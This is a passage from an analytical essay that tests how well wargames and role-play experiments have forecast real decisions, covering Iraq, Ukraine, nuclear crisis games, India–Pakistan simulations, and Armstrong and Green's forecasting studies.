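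The participants hedged most of these warnings with "may" or "could" and considered worst cases as well as likely ones, so almost no outcome could have proved them wrong. Their firmer statements did less well. They judged a democratic government unfeasible, but Iraqis elected a parliament in 2005, during the violence. They also agreed that the United States would not intervene without coalition support, except in dire circumstances such as the use of weapons of mass destruction. In 2003 the United States invaded although no such weapons had been used and the UN Security Council had not backed the war, though Britain and a few other allies joined it.

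Desert Crossing also assumed a force of 400,000 troops, about 240,000 more than the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, later approved. Thomas Blanton, whose archive obtained the documents, concluded in CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* that Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000. We can't test that against the war, because the government never sent that many. If the larger force would have kept order, the seminar's forecast was too pessimistic and looks accurate only because fewer troops went.

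Desert Crossing was also probably not a wargame. In the Hoover Institution's description, Central Command presented a draft plan and participants discussed its risks, which is closer to a panel of experts than to a contest between opposing sides. Strother calls a later State Department study, the Future of Iraq Project, prescient as well. Officials could reach the main conclusions without a game, as Robert Johnson's group did on Vietnam.

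The warning had little effect. Before the invasion, Zinni, by then retired, urged Central Command to "dust off Desert Crossing" and learned that staff there had never heard of it. Victor Renuart, an Air Force general, has said instead that planners considered the conclusions and rejected them because they required too many armoured divisions.

A second game from before the invasion is weaker evidence of foresight. In Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy. He used commercial ships and other unconventional means of attack to defeat a simulated American naval battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024). He complained that year that the game was "rigged" and mentioned a report he had already sent to superiors, so the result was on record before the war. Nate Jones, who obtained the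 report, argued in The Washington Post that it foreshadowed the difficulties in Iraq. But the insurgents in Iraq never fought an American fleet, and almost any guerrilla war would confirm the broad lesson that cheap weapons can hurt a rich army.

### Ukraine: the first week and the first year

Marine Corps University ran a four-day game about a Russian invasion of Ukraine in the two weeks before the real invasion began on 24 February 2022. James Lacey, Tim Barrick and Nathan Barrick did not publish the result until 2 March, in *The Wargame Before the War* on War on the Rocks. One of them had run the game and the other two had played the opposing sides, so they were assessing their own game. Independent evidence supports the game's timing but not its reported result. The Atlantic Council lists a panel at the university on 9 February about building a game quickly for the Ukraine crisis, and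 the podcast note for Barrick and Brown's *Wargaming and the Russo-Ukraine War* places such a panel two weeks before the invasion.

Troop movements in the game were much like those in the first five days of the war. The Russian players sent a tank army past Kharkiv towards the bend of the river Dnieper, attacked towards Kyiv from Belarus and made their fastest gains out of Crimea. Lacey and the Barricks acknowledged two main differences. The real army pushed harder west of the Dnieper, and in the south it turned for a time towards Mariupol. They added that the players had discussed both moves, but counting discussed moves is too generous, since players discuss many more moves than they make. A much simpler forecast would also have identified the main lines of attack, because Russia had massed troops in Belarus, near Kharkiv and in Crimea, and armies usually attack from where they are already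 positioned.

The game was badly wrong about the air war. Its number of Russian strikes on the first day was almost exactly right, but the players aimed all of them at Ukraine's air force and air defences. By the third day they had practically destroyed the air force and lost 30 to 40 Russian aircraft. The real commanders spread their strikes over more kinds of target and sent in ground troops at the same time. On the fifth day of the real war, Ukraine was reportedly still flying 30 or more sorties a day.

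The game's record on losses is mixed. In the game, Ukraine withdrew most of its troops from the Donbas, where they had faced Russian-backed separatists since 2014. The Russians overran at least six battalions, and air attacks hurt the rest as they withdrew to the Dnieper. Lacey and the Barricks pointed to early reports of Ukrainian units suffering heavy losses as they left the Donbas lines. But in the actual war, Ukraine's main force stayed in the Donbas and fought there for months.

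The game may also have matched the war in motive. The Russian players limited their fire and spared four regional headquarters because they hoped for a quick surrender and wanted Ukrainian commanders to be able to communicate it. Lacey and the Barricks thought the Kremlin had reasoned in much the same way, since it too held back much of its artillery and air power. They inferred this from press reports and from how the attack looked, not from Russian documents.

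Many observers expected Russia to take Ukraine's main cities quickly. The game could not settle whether it would, because it covered only the opening days and ended with the defences north of Kyiv intact. Afterwards, on 2 March, its organisers expected the Russian army to learn from its early mistakes and renew its advance. When they reopened the game about a month later, they started from the assumption that Russia would wear Ukraine down and occupy the whole country within four months, so the first game had not led them to abandon the common expectation of Russian success. They also wrote that nothing in the war had much surprised them, yet in the same article they said President Zelensky had rallied Western support beyond what anyone could have foreseen.

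The second game is better evidence because Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022) appeared in early spring, before most of the events that the players were trying to foresee. Each turn now covered three months, and the advisers included a retired Ukrainian colonel and two experts on decision-making inside Russia. The organisers had assumed a Russian victory, but the players found that Russia lacked the strength to conquer Kyiv, Odesa or Kharkiv. In the war itself, Russia took none of these cities. Correcting the organisers' assumptions is the benefit that Schelling claimed for gaming.

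They wrongly thought Ukraine's army was too weak to retake the occupied territories. In September 2022 Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region, and in November it entered the city of Kherson. All the players agreed on a forecast of indefinite stalemate, which fits 2023 much better. The article also allowed for a sudden Ukrainian collapse and suggested discussing an outright Ukrainian victory, so it offers some support for almost any outcome.

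The result also depended partly on the control team's assumptions. The team assumed that one armed drone in ten would destroy a vehicle each day. With about 50 drones in the air, that came to 150 vehicles a month and 1,350 by Christmas, which helped leave Russia short of armour in the game. The organisers thought the rate was too low, and a different rate would have changed how soon the Russian offensive stalled.

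The player in the role of Vladimir Putin also chose differently from the real one. The generals in the game advised concentrating on eastern Ukraine, but the player overruled them, demanded Odesa for political reasons and used up the reserves without taking it. In the same weeks, the real Putin gave up the attack on Kyiv and moved the main effort east, much as the game's generals had advised.

### Games about a Russian nuclear strike

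American officials had been gaming Russian nuclear use for years before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2016 President Obama's national security staff played a game in which Russia invaded a Baltic country, began to lose and fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO forces. The journalist Fred Kaplan described what followed in *The Bomb* (2020), published two years before the war.

The deputies, the officials just below cabinet rank, played first. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real*, the military officers among them wanted to respond with nuclear weapons, while a civilian proposed that NATO, which was winning, keep fighting with conventional weapons and rally the world against Russia. After hours of discussion, a majority agreed with the civilian. Schlosser, in *The threat of nuclear war is growing by the day*, identifies him as Colin Kahl, then an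 adviser to Vice President Biden.

About a month later, the cabinet members and military chiefs played the same scenario. Someone again suggested a conventional response. As Kaplan recalled in KUNR's *The threat of nuclear war hangs over the Russia-Ukraine crisis* (2022), everyone else thought this would destroy NATO, because allies relied on an American promise to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Choosing a target was harder, because bombing the invaders would have killed civilians in an allied country and bombing Russia might have started an all-out nuclear war. The group chose Belarus, which had no part in the imagined invasion.

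Each group held only one session, as did the mathematicians and social scientists at RAND, so rank may not explain the difference. But anyone who read about only one of the sessions would have thought American officials broadly agreed on what to do.

Later games are less well documented. In 2019 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, ran games in which Russia invaded Ukraine and then used a nuclear weapon there. The results are secret. One participant told Schlosser that "there were no happy outcomes", but that was in 2022, after the invasion, so the remark is not a documented forecast. In February 2020 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, joined an exercise in which Russia fired a low-yield weapon at a NATO site and the United States replied with one of its own. Officials told reporters about the exercise the next day but did not disclose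 what happened in it after the American strike.

By June 2022, President Biden's advisers were considering almost entirely non-nuclear responses to a Russian nuclear detonation, according to a New York Times report quoted in Press Watch's *Why isn't the media taking the threat of nuclear war more seriously* (2022). In October, American intelligence intercepted Russian officers discussing nuclear use. Sanger (2024), in *Biden's Armageddon Moment*, reports that the CIA put the chance of a nuclear strike at 50 per cent or more if Ukraine shattered the Russian lines and seemed about to retake Crimea. Officials and think tanks were simulating such cases at the time. One simulation began with a Ukrainian offensive that threatened Crimea. In another, Moscow demanded an end to Western arms deliveries, and in the session that Sanger watched, a nuclear detonation succeeded in splitting NATO.

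Nobody had reported a Russian nuclear strike by 26 August 2026, when Bivens (2026), in *Ukraine and Our Wildly Reckless Flirtation With a Nuclear War*, was still warning of the danger. This tells us little about the games, because most of them began with a strike, or led players to one, and then turned to how Washington should respond. Those responses remain untested. The CIA's estimate is untested too, because it depended on a Ukrainian drive into Crimea that never happened. Events near Kherson came closer to testing a related fear. According to Egypt Independent, officials thought Russia might use a nuclear weapon if Ukrainian troops surrounded whole Russian units there. Russia lost the city, but it withdrew its troops across the river first.

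In their 2022 planning, officials who faced a real danger leaned towards the deputies' side of the 2016 split. Sanger was told that the response would have to be non-nuclear, though it might be a conventional attack on the units responsible. This is only weak support for the deputies' answer. Ukraine is not a NATO member, so the argument about keeping a promise to allies had less force. Kahl was by then the Pentagon's head of policy, and Avril Haines, another of the 2016 deputies, was director of national intelligence, so some of the same people may have held to the same view. The officials were also planning in advance rather than deciding after an explosion.

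### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan and struck it on 7 May. The two countries fought for 88 hours with aircraft, missiles and drones. The fighting grew sharply worse late on 9 May, War on the Rocks reports, and the United States, fearing rapid escalation, pressed for a ceasefire, which came on 10 May. Indian commanders say they stopped because they had achieved their aims, although The Jerusalem Post (2026) says American pressure played a part in the background.

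The most useful earlier game took place at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, on 17–18 September 2019. Seven months before, there had been a similar crisis in which a bombing killed 40 Indian security personnel, India bombed a site near Balakot in Pakistan, and Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft and returned its pilot. The organisers divided analysts into an Indian and a Pakistani team and asked them what the two governments would do, not what they should do.

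The Indian team expected India to punish Pakistan for the total harm done by past attacks, so the number killed in the latest one would matter less. The Stimson Center traces this idea, "cumulative retribution", to an October 2013 report on an earlier crisis simulation. The idea fits 2025 well, when an attack that killed fewer people than the one in 2019 brought a much heavier Indian response. But the victims at Pahalgam were civilians and India had better weapons by then, which may also explain the heavier response. Someone in 2019 could have made the same forecast by noticing that each Indian reprisal had gone further than the last, but that pattern did not yet exist in 2013.

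The teams also discussed a "move three dilemma", in which India would retaliate for an attack, Pakistan would respond, and the third move would lead either to general war or to a way out. The real crisis went through several more rounds before it ended. Indian participants in the game objected to counting the moves this way, because they saw the terrorist attack as the first move. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) records that the two sides still disagreed in 2025 about where the crisis had started.

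The teams differed most over how a war would end. The Pakistani team was confident that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if a limited Indian ground offensive seized significant territory, while the Indian team thought Pakistan would look for a way to stop. India launched no ground offensive in 2025, so neither forecast was tested. The Indian team came closer on outside mediation. It thought both governments might count on other powers to step in once the war was hot, whereas the Pakistani team believed mediators had their best chance early. American pressure for a ceasefire grew after the fighting had intensified.

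The analysts also expected future crises to be harder for outsiders to manage, yet this one was over in four days. Crises between India and Pakistan have usually ended this way. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) examines five that ended after American mediation, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Indian and Pakistani leaders have handled escalation rather adeptly after the initial violence. A forecaster who ran no game and always predicted that Washington would intervene and both sides would stop would have done as well as the Indian team.

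Players in other games went to war more readily. *An India-Pakistan nuclear war (in a war game)*, by Abhijit Iyer-Mitra, an Indian analyst who took part in a series of them, describes a 2015 session in Dubai. He writes that the games almost always "hurtle into war" because they leave out cautious civil servants, worried businesses and regional politicians. Even so, the Pakistani players in Dubai did not use nuclear weapons first. When an Indian air strike apparently set off one of their warheads by accident, they chose to ignore it. That restraint is consistent with 2025, when neither country used nuclear weapons, but neither country has used them in any other crisis between the two.

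The game that differed most from reality was scripted. *India and Pakistan* (Taylor, 2001) describes a crisis set in 2003 that the United States Naval War College presented to participants in 1998 and 1999. Guerrillas shot down an aircraft carrying Indian ministers, India bombed targets in Pakistan while declaring limited aims, and Pakistan counter-attacked on the ground. When Indian forces threatened to cut the country in two, Pakistan fired four nuclear warheads, and India later launched twelve. The organisers told participants that this was not a prediction. The events of May 2025 matched only the outline of the early steps, with an attack in Kashmir followed by Indian strikes with declared limits.

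The senior Pakistani delegate at the January 1999 session said afterwards that, if the script had left the choice to the players, Pakistan would have asked for a ceasefire during the first move. In March, American officials and business executives predicted that rising tension alone would lead investors to assume the worst and set off an international financial crisis. When the Kargil conflict broke out in Kashmir later that year, markets were calmer than the officials and executives had expected. Taylor, whose account of the games was not published until 2001, suspected that people in simulations tend to expect escalation.

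The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan may not be a fair test of that suspicion, because it could have gone further. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* (2026) reports a study in which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned that AI-generated disinformation could easily have turned the fighting into a longer war. A peaceful ending does not prove that a pessimistic game was wrong, and the same problem affects the Cuban missile crisis as a test.

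### Military operations and political choices

| Game | On record before the event? | Forecast | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert Crossing, 1999 | Yes | Disorder in Iraq, even with 400,000 troops | Insurgency and civil war, with far fewer troops | Good on the aftermath, untested on troop numbers |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Yes, in a classified report | Low-tech attacks can defeat American forces | Costly insurgency, no comparable naval battle | Loose match |
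| Marine Corps University, February 2022 | No, published a week into the war | Attack on several axes; Ukraine's air force gone in three days | Similar axes; the air force survived | Good on the ground, wrong in the air |
| Marine Corps University, spring 2022 | Yes, for later events | Russia stalls; Ukraine cannot retake land | Russia stalled; Ukraine retook much land | Right about Russia, wrong about Ukraine in 2022 |
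| American nuclear games, 2016–2020 | Yes, except 2019 | Officials split between nuclear and conventional replies | No Russian strike | Untested |
| Naval War College, 1998–99 | No, published in 2001 | Early financial panic (the nuclear war was scripted) | Calmer markets during Kargil | Too pessimistic |
| Dubai, 2015 | Yes | War, but no Pakistani nuclear first use | Four days of fighting, no nuclear use | Match, but the usual outcome |
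| Stimson Center, 2019 | Yes | Harsher Indian reprisals; teams split on how war ends | Harsher strikes, then a ceasefire | Good on reprisals, untested on nuclear use |

Games seem to have done better on military operations than on political decisions, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. Their clearest military success was predicting the axes of attack in Ukraine, which were also the easiest thing to predict without a game. They made two of their worst errors on military questions too, by predicting that Russia would destroy Ukraine's air force and that Ukraine's army would be weak. Desert Crossing did well on a political subject, the struggle for power after a government falls.

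Players predicted what an army or a society could sustain more reliably than what a few leaders would choose. They could work out that Russia would run short of tanks and trained infantry, but not that Putin would take his generals' advice. In 2016 two groups of American officials chose opposite responses to the same simulated nuclear attack, and in 2019 the Indian and Pakistani teams disagreed about when a war would stop.

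Games are especially poor evidence about how fighting stops, because many of them end before the players have to stop it. The February 2022 game ran out of time after a few days of imagined war. In Kaplan's account, nobody in the senior group of 2016 wanted to continue after the strike on Belarus. Former officials told The Cipher Brief that nuclear games often end after the first exchange because no one can predict, or wants to predict, what happens next. Players in those games don't have to find a way out of the conflict, as the governments of India and Pakistan had to do within four days.

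## How often do role-players arrive at the decision that was really made?

Each of the official games on Vietnam, Iraq and Ukraine ran only once or twice, so even together they can't give an accuracy rate. Two forecasting researchers, J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania and Kesten Green, who began this work at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, obtained one from short role-plays, mostly with students. They had many separate groups act out each real conflict and counted how many groups reached the decision that the real parties had made. Most of the conflicts were about pay, business or subsidies.

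### How an experiment works

One of Green's cases was a 1975 dispute between Syria and Iraq. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, which cut the flow into Iraq, which depended almost completely on the river for water. Troops massed on the border between them, and Saudi Arabia called the two governments together to seek a peaceful solution.

To turn this into an experiment, the researcher writes a short description that stops just before the decision. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends about a page, because players can't retain much more. The researcher disguises the parties with invented names, so Syria becomes "Midistan", and lists the decisions the parties might have made. The water dispute had three: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria releases more water.

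Each player receives one role and reads it before the description of the situation, because a role affects how people interpret facts. The players then meet in groups, with one player for each role, and negotiate, usually for an hour or less. They may improvise as long as they stay in character. A dispute between nurses and their managers needed five players, two for each side and a mediator. If the two sides had not settled within half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help.

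At the end, each player marks the decision on the list that fits what the group did. Players who ran out of time mark what they think would have happened next. The researcher compares these answers with the real decision. Other people, who play no role, read the same description and choose the decision they think the real parties made.

These role-plays have no control team, so the result depends only on the players and on what the researcher wrote for them.

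### The scores

Armstrong's early experiments covered five conflicts. On average, role-players matched the real decision 56 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for people who only gave an opinion.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, also tested game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Green wrote to 558 of them, and 21 sent forecasts. Across six conflicts, game theorists scored 37 per cent and role-players 64 per cent. One of the conflicts had no opponent in the room, and Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalculated the results without it. Game theorists then scored 28 per cent, about the same as picking at random from the lists, while students using unaided judgement scored 27 per cent and role-players 61 per cent. Leaving out that conflict removed almost all of the game theorists'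 lead over the students but hardly changed the role-players' result.

Some commentators suggested that game theory might suit other types of conflict better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts, including the water dispute, of types that game theorists had tried to forecast in their own published work. The combined results, in percentages of correct forecasts, were these:

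| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Role-players (groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand subsidies | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 (14) |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 (10) |
| Appliance maker offers a sales plan to supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 (12) |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 (10) |
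| British Steel managers argue over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 (17) |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 (10) |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 (10) |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 (22) |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 (105) |

Three of the eight were employment disputes, three were business decisions, one was a protest and only one was between states. (The students' average appears as 32 per cent in Green's 2004 working paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*.)

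Green also expressed the gain as a reduction in error. In the supermarket case, game theorists were wrong 77 per cent of the time and role-players 25 per cent, a reduction of 68 per cent. The reduction was 24 per cent for the artists' protest and averaged 47 per cent over the eight conflicts.

Even so, a single group of role-players was wrong nearly two times in five. The typical official wargame is played only once, so it would miss just as often if it were as accurate as these role-plays. Combining several groups' decisions gave better forecasts. When Green took the most common decision in each conflict as the forecast, role-players were right in seven of the eight and game theorists in three. The role-players' one miss was the artists' protest, in which the government gave in but most groups reached some kind of compromise.

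Few people expect this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Armstrong and Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists, 40 per cent for student role-players and 30 per cent for students using their own judgement.

### Thinking about a role and playing it

Negotiators often hear that they should put themselves in the other side's shoes. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested that advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 second-year university students to think about how each party would see the situation and then forecast its decision. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the university students 33 per cent, while guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts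 together were right 60 per cent of the time. In an earlier test, Armstrong gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of forecasters, and their forecasts hardly differed from those of people who had not seen the roles.

Armstrong's explanation is that each side's move depends on the other's last one, and nobody can follow a long chain of such moves in their head. That is plausible, but role-players also differ from forecasters in deciding what to do themselves rather than judging what somebody else did.

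The conflict that Armstrong left out in 2002 helps to separate the two explanations. American regulators had recommended that the Upjohn company withdraw its drug Panalba, but its board chose to fight them. Armstrong had groups of seven play the board, with no regulators present. Of 83 groups, 76 per cent made the real board's choice and none withdrew the drug. Of 64 people who gave an opinion instead, only 34 per cent expected the board to fight, so playing the role helped a great deal even without an opponent.

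Group discussion also mattered. In another researcher's version of the Panalba experiment, 39 per cent of role-players who voted alone wanted to withdraw the drug, but none of the boards that met chose to. A wargame with only one person playing each leader may therefore miss the effect of discussion, which a simulated cabinet would include. Panalba is also the only conflict in which game theorists predicted the decision more accurately than role-players did, with 84 per cent correct, perhaps because a company protecting its profits resembles game theory's self-interested actor.

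Unaided experts did little better than students. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, put their accuracy at 32 per cent over eight conflicts. Experts' confidence was not a reliable guide to their accuracy either. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release on a related study, experts were right in 28 per cent of the forecasts they felt sure of and 41 per cent of those they doubted.

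Experts forecast better when they used past cases systematically. In the method that Green and Armstrong call structured analogies, each expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar they are, and matches each one's outcome to one of the possible decisions in the current conflict. An administrator, rather than the expert, then derives a forecast from the ratings. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), experts using this method were right 45 per cent of the time. The figure was 46 per cent in the study published four years later.

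Experts who could name at least two analogies, and who had direct experience of the closest one, predicted the real decision 60 per cent of the time, about as often as student role-players did. Such experts would be hard to find for a nuclear crisis, because hardly anyone alive has helped to manage two confrontations between nuclear powers.

### Weak points in the test

Researchers may choose a conflict because its outcome surprised people, and Armstrong warned in 2001 that this would make opinions look less accurate than they are. The table shows signs of this. In the three conflicts from Armstrong's own experiments (the artists, the footballers and the supermarkets), unaided students averaged 11 per cent correct, when guessing would have scored 25. Students who merely lacked information would have scored about as well as chance, so these students must have been drawn to the wrong answer.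 In the five conflicts that Green added, unaided students averaged 43 per cent against a chance level of 30. Role-players beat the unaided students by 44 points in Armstrong's conflicts and by 23 in Green's, where the outcomes were less surprising.

Green checked for a similar bias against game theorists by splitting the conflicts into the four they found easiest and the four hardest. Role-players' error was 49 per cent lower than the game theorists' in the easy conflicts and 45 per cent lower in the hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain why the role-players did better.

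Hindsight could also enter through the description of the conflict, because its writer usually knows the outcome and may unintentionally include facts that point to it. Green based the description of the telephone takeover partly on an article published after the deal. Green did take precautions, such as interviewing the three main people in the pay-grade dispute and showing them drafts. But the researchers wrote only two of the lists of possible decisions, those for the football players and the nurses, before the conflict ended.

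Scoring also required judgement. Green asked five people to compare each option with what had happened, and for three conflicts, including the water dispute, most thought that no option matched completely. One objected that the "correct" answer implied Syria would release enough water to meet Iraq's needs, although the account of the real decision did not say so. The raters then scored every option for usefulness from 0 to 10. Role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6, game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1, so this looser standard did not change the order.

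The experiments measured what game theorists do when someone sends them a practical problem, which was Green's stated aim. The low scores are weaker evidence about game theory itself. Fewer than one in 25 of the game theorists Green first approached took part, and in the 2002 study they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. There is no evidence that the participants built formal models. Six others declined because they thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to such problems.

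The reliability of these results depends more on the number of conflicts than on the number of groups. If role-playing and game theorists' forecasts were equally good, role-players would do better in all eight conflicts only one time in 256, so the ranking is unlikely to be luck. The 62 per cent average is much less certain. Even if the eight conflicts had been chosen at random, which they were not, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 79 per cent.

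Finally, the two researchers had a stake in the method. Four of the six conflicts in the 2002 paper came from Armstrong's earlier work. Armstrong expected reviewers to reject the unwelcome findings, and with the editor's permission he told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green answered the reviewers' criticisms reasonably. He then published a favourable assessment of the paper in the same journal. Armstrong disclosed all this, acknowledged that the experimenters had started with a hypothesis, and asked somebody who believed in game theory to repeat the work. Three years later, Green still knew of no comparison of the methods except his and Armstrong's.

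### From pay disputes to military crises

Armstrong and Green have recommended role-playing for decisions well beyond strikes and takeovers. After the 2002 study, Armstrong cited its results in Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, to argue for role-playing in the war on terrorism. In 2001 he had counted the Pentagon's Vietnam games as a success for role-playing, saying they had found bombing worse than not bombing, but the 1964 games never compared the two.

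The water dispute is the only direct evidence about states. Nine of ten role-playing groups had Syria release water, as it did. But six of eight game theorists also predicted this, and with one more correct answer they would have nearly matched the role-players' accuracy. Anyone who predicted peace in every crisis would also have been right. None of the eight conflicts ended in violence, so the experiments can't show whether role-players would choose war in a crisis where real governments did.

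In this dispute, about half of the students who only read the description chose one of the two violent options, compared with one in ten of the groups that negotiated. Taylor had suspected the players in the India–Pakistan games of expecting escalation, but here the readers seemed more likely to expect it, while most of the players reached a settlement. Meeting face to face may have helped Green's players settle. The mediator had arranged for the real parties to meet that way too, but governments in a military crisis often communicate through troop movements and late messages.

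The football dispute is the closest parallel to a forecast of escalation, and the only one whose outcome Armstrong predicted in advance. The role-players' description of the dispute drew on reports published on 1 February 1982, before negotiations began. Six of ten role-plays led to a strike, while only 27 per cent of the people who gave opinions at the time expected one. Armstrong's prediction of a strike appeared in the Philadelphia Inquirer on 8 July, and the players later walked out for most of the season. An insurance company had been selling strike cover on the assumption that a strike was much less likely than Armstrong predicted.

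That was a good forecast, made while the outcome was still open, but it is only one. The game theorists whom Green consulted almost two decades later also did better on this dispute than their score suggests. They scored only 29 per cent, but 88 per cent of their forecasts were for a strike, split evenly between a short, a medium and a long one. The 88 per cent figure would matter more to a government that wants to know whether shooting will start at all.

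Role-playing may also predict crises with many parties less well, even if students choose as presidents do. Armstrong thinks it works best when two sides interact. Armstrong's example with many parties is the mock party convention that students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia have staged since 1908 to predict presidential candidates, with players for the states and interest groups. Between 1936 and 1984 they were right eight times out of twelve, as often as the opinion polls. A confrontation that involves allies, mediators and rival services within each government may be closer to a convention than to a two-sided pay dispute.

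The figure of 62 per cent therefore does not estimate how often a military game will be right. The comparison between methods probably carries over better to military games, because role-players beat the other forecasters in all eight conflicts, including the one between states. A defence ministry that asks a specialist to imagine an adversary's response has good reason to have ten groups act it out as well. Estimating an accuracy rate for crises would require repeating the procedure on a few dozen confrontations, chosen by a fixed rule so that some ended in war, and checking whether the groups that fought were mostly playing crises in which governments had also fought.

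## Do people in a game decide as leaders in a real crisis would?

Students who acted out disputes in Green and Armstrong's experiments reached the same decision as the real parties about three times in five, but most of those disputes concerned pay or business, and none ended in violence. A war game is further from the events it represents, because nobody dies, few players have ever advised a president, and a crisis that would last for days has to fit into an afternoon. Some of these differences make players reckless, as critics usually assume, but others hide ways in which a real crisis could get worse, and for a few nobody knows which way they skew the results.

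### Invented deaths and real ones

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) used seven short games to test whether a military that loses a drone retaliates less than one that loses an aircraft with a crew. The 28 players all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. They played in teams of three to five, each acting as the planning staff of an American air headquarters. In the scenario, Katunia, an invented country in a territorial dispute with an American ally, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory, and the wreck had fallen on Katunian soil. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned the players to one of two versions, so that four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone and three had lost a plane whose four crew members died. Each team had thirty minutes to write a response plan for its commander.

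None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike, and all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft did. Seven games are very few, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have proposed a strike whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that all three would be assigned the crewed version is 1 in 35. In a survey, 158 American officers also chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

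Players in the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill. But in the other teams, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off", and two teams planned to send forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies. Fictional deaths can evidently make people angry, or at least make them talk as if they were.

Real shootdowns offer a rough check on these results. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States replied with a cyber attack. All three cases support the direction of the effect, with weaker retaliation for drones than for crewed aircraft. The Iranian case is stronger evidence than the Turkish ones because it happened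 after Lin-Greenberg had written up a version of the wargames in 2018.

Real cases give less support to how far the players went. The United States did not bomb Cuba in October 1962 after Soviet officers there shot down an American reconnaissance plane, or North Korea in 1969 after it shot down another and killed 31 Americans. Russia did not attack Turkey itself after Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015. Retaliation in those cases risked war with a nuclear power or its allies, which may not have been true of Katunia. Governments do sometimes strike back, as Israel did against Syrian air defences in 2018 after it lost a fighter. The players were also writing a recommendation that a commander, and then a president, could refuse. Killing a crew probably does make retaliation more likely, as the games suggest, but they seem to exaggerate how likely it is.

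Fear is harder to reproduce in a game than anger. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, quotes Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother the president in 1962, on how the pressure of the crisis affected experienced men. It brought out unexpected strengths in some, but for others it was "too overwhelming". Anderson thinks a simulation can give officials only a taste of this pressure. Lin-Greenberg suspects that low stakes make players accept more risk than they would in reality. This is plausible if fear makes a leader careful, but a leader too frightened to think might do worse than any player.

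### Thirty minutes and a form to fill in

Games also compress time. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour, whereas the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 lasted 88 hours, and governments in many crises have longer. A team that must decide in thirty minutes can't wait for better intelligence, sleep on a decision or see whether the other side backs down. In most crises the short limit probably biases games towards early and forceful action. The bias reverses when a leader has just heard that missiles are in flight, because that leader would have only minutes to decide.

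Players may also feel that they have to do something. Russia had let the matter drop, but none of the four drone teams did. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts, a higher alert level or a show of force, and one player objected that doing nothing "gives them a win". Real officials also worry about looking weak, so part of this is realistic. But people who have set aside time to respond to a crisis, and have to hand in a plan at the end, are unlikely to propose doing nothing. A researcher could measure this by running some games with trivial opening events and counting how many teams still propose a response.

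### The last turn

When players know which turn is the last, nobody can punish them for what they do in it. SIGNAL, a board and online game about three invented countries, has five rounds. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that they fixed the number so the board game would fit into a scheduled event, and that they expected players to act differently because they knew which round was last.

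Suppose that an attack gains a player 3 points and that the attacker loses 4 if the victim retaliates in the next round. In an early round the attacker ends up a point down, but in round five, the last, the attacker keeps all 3 points because the victim can't retaliate. If the game could instead stop after any round, with a probability *p* that another follows, the expected loss from retaliation would be 4*p*, and an attack would gain points on average only if *p* were below three-quarters. If everyone expects an attack in round five whatever they do, they also gain nothing by holding back in round four. People in experiments seldom reason that far ahead, though Letchford and colleagues note that their play comes closer to this reasoning as the end approaches. A random ending would reduce the problem, and researchers can check for it in existing data by leaving out the last round.

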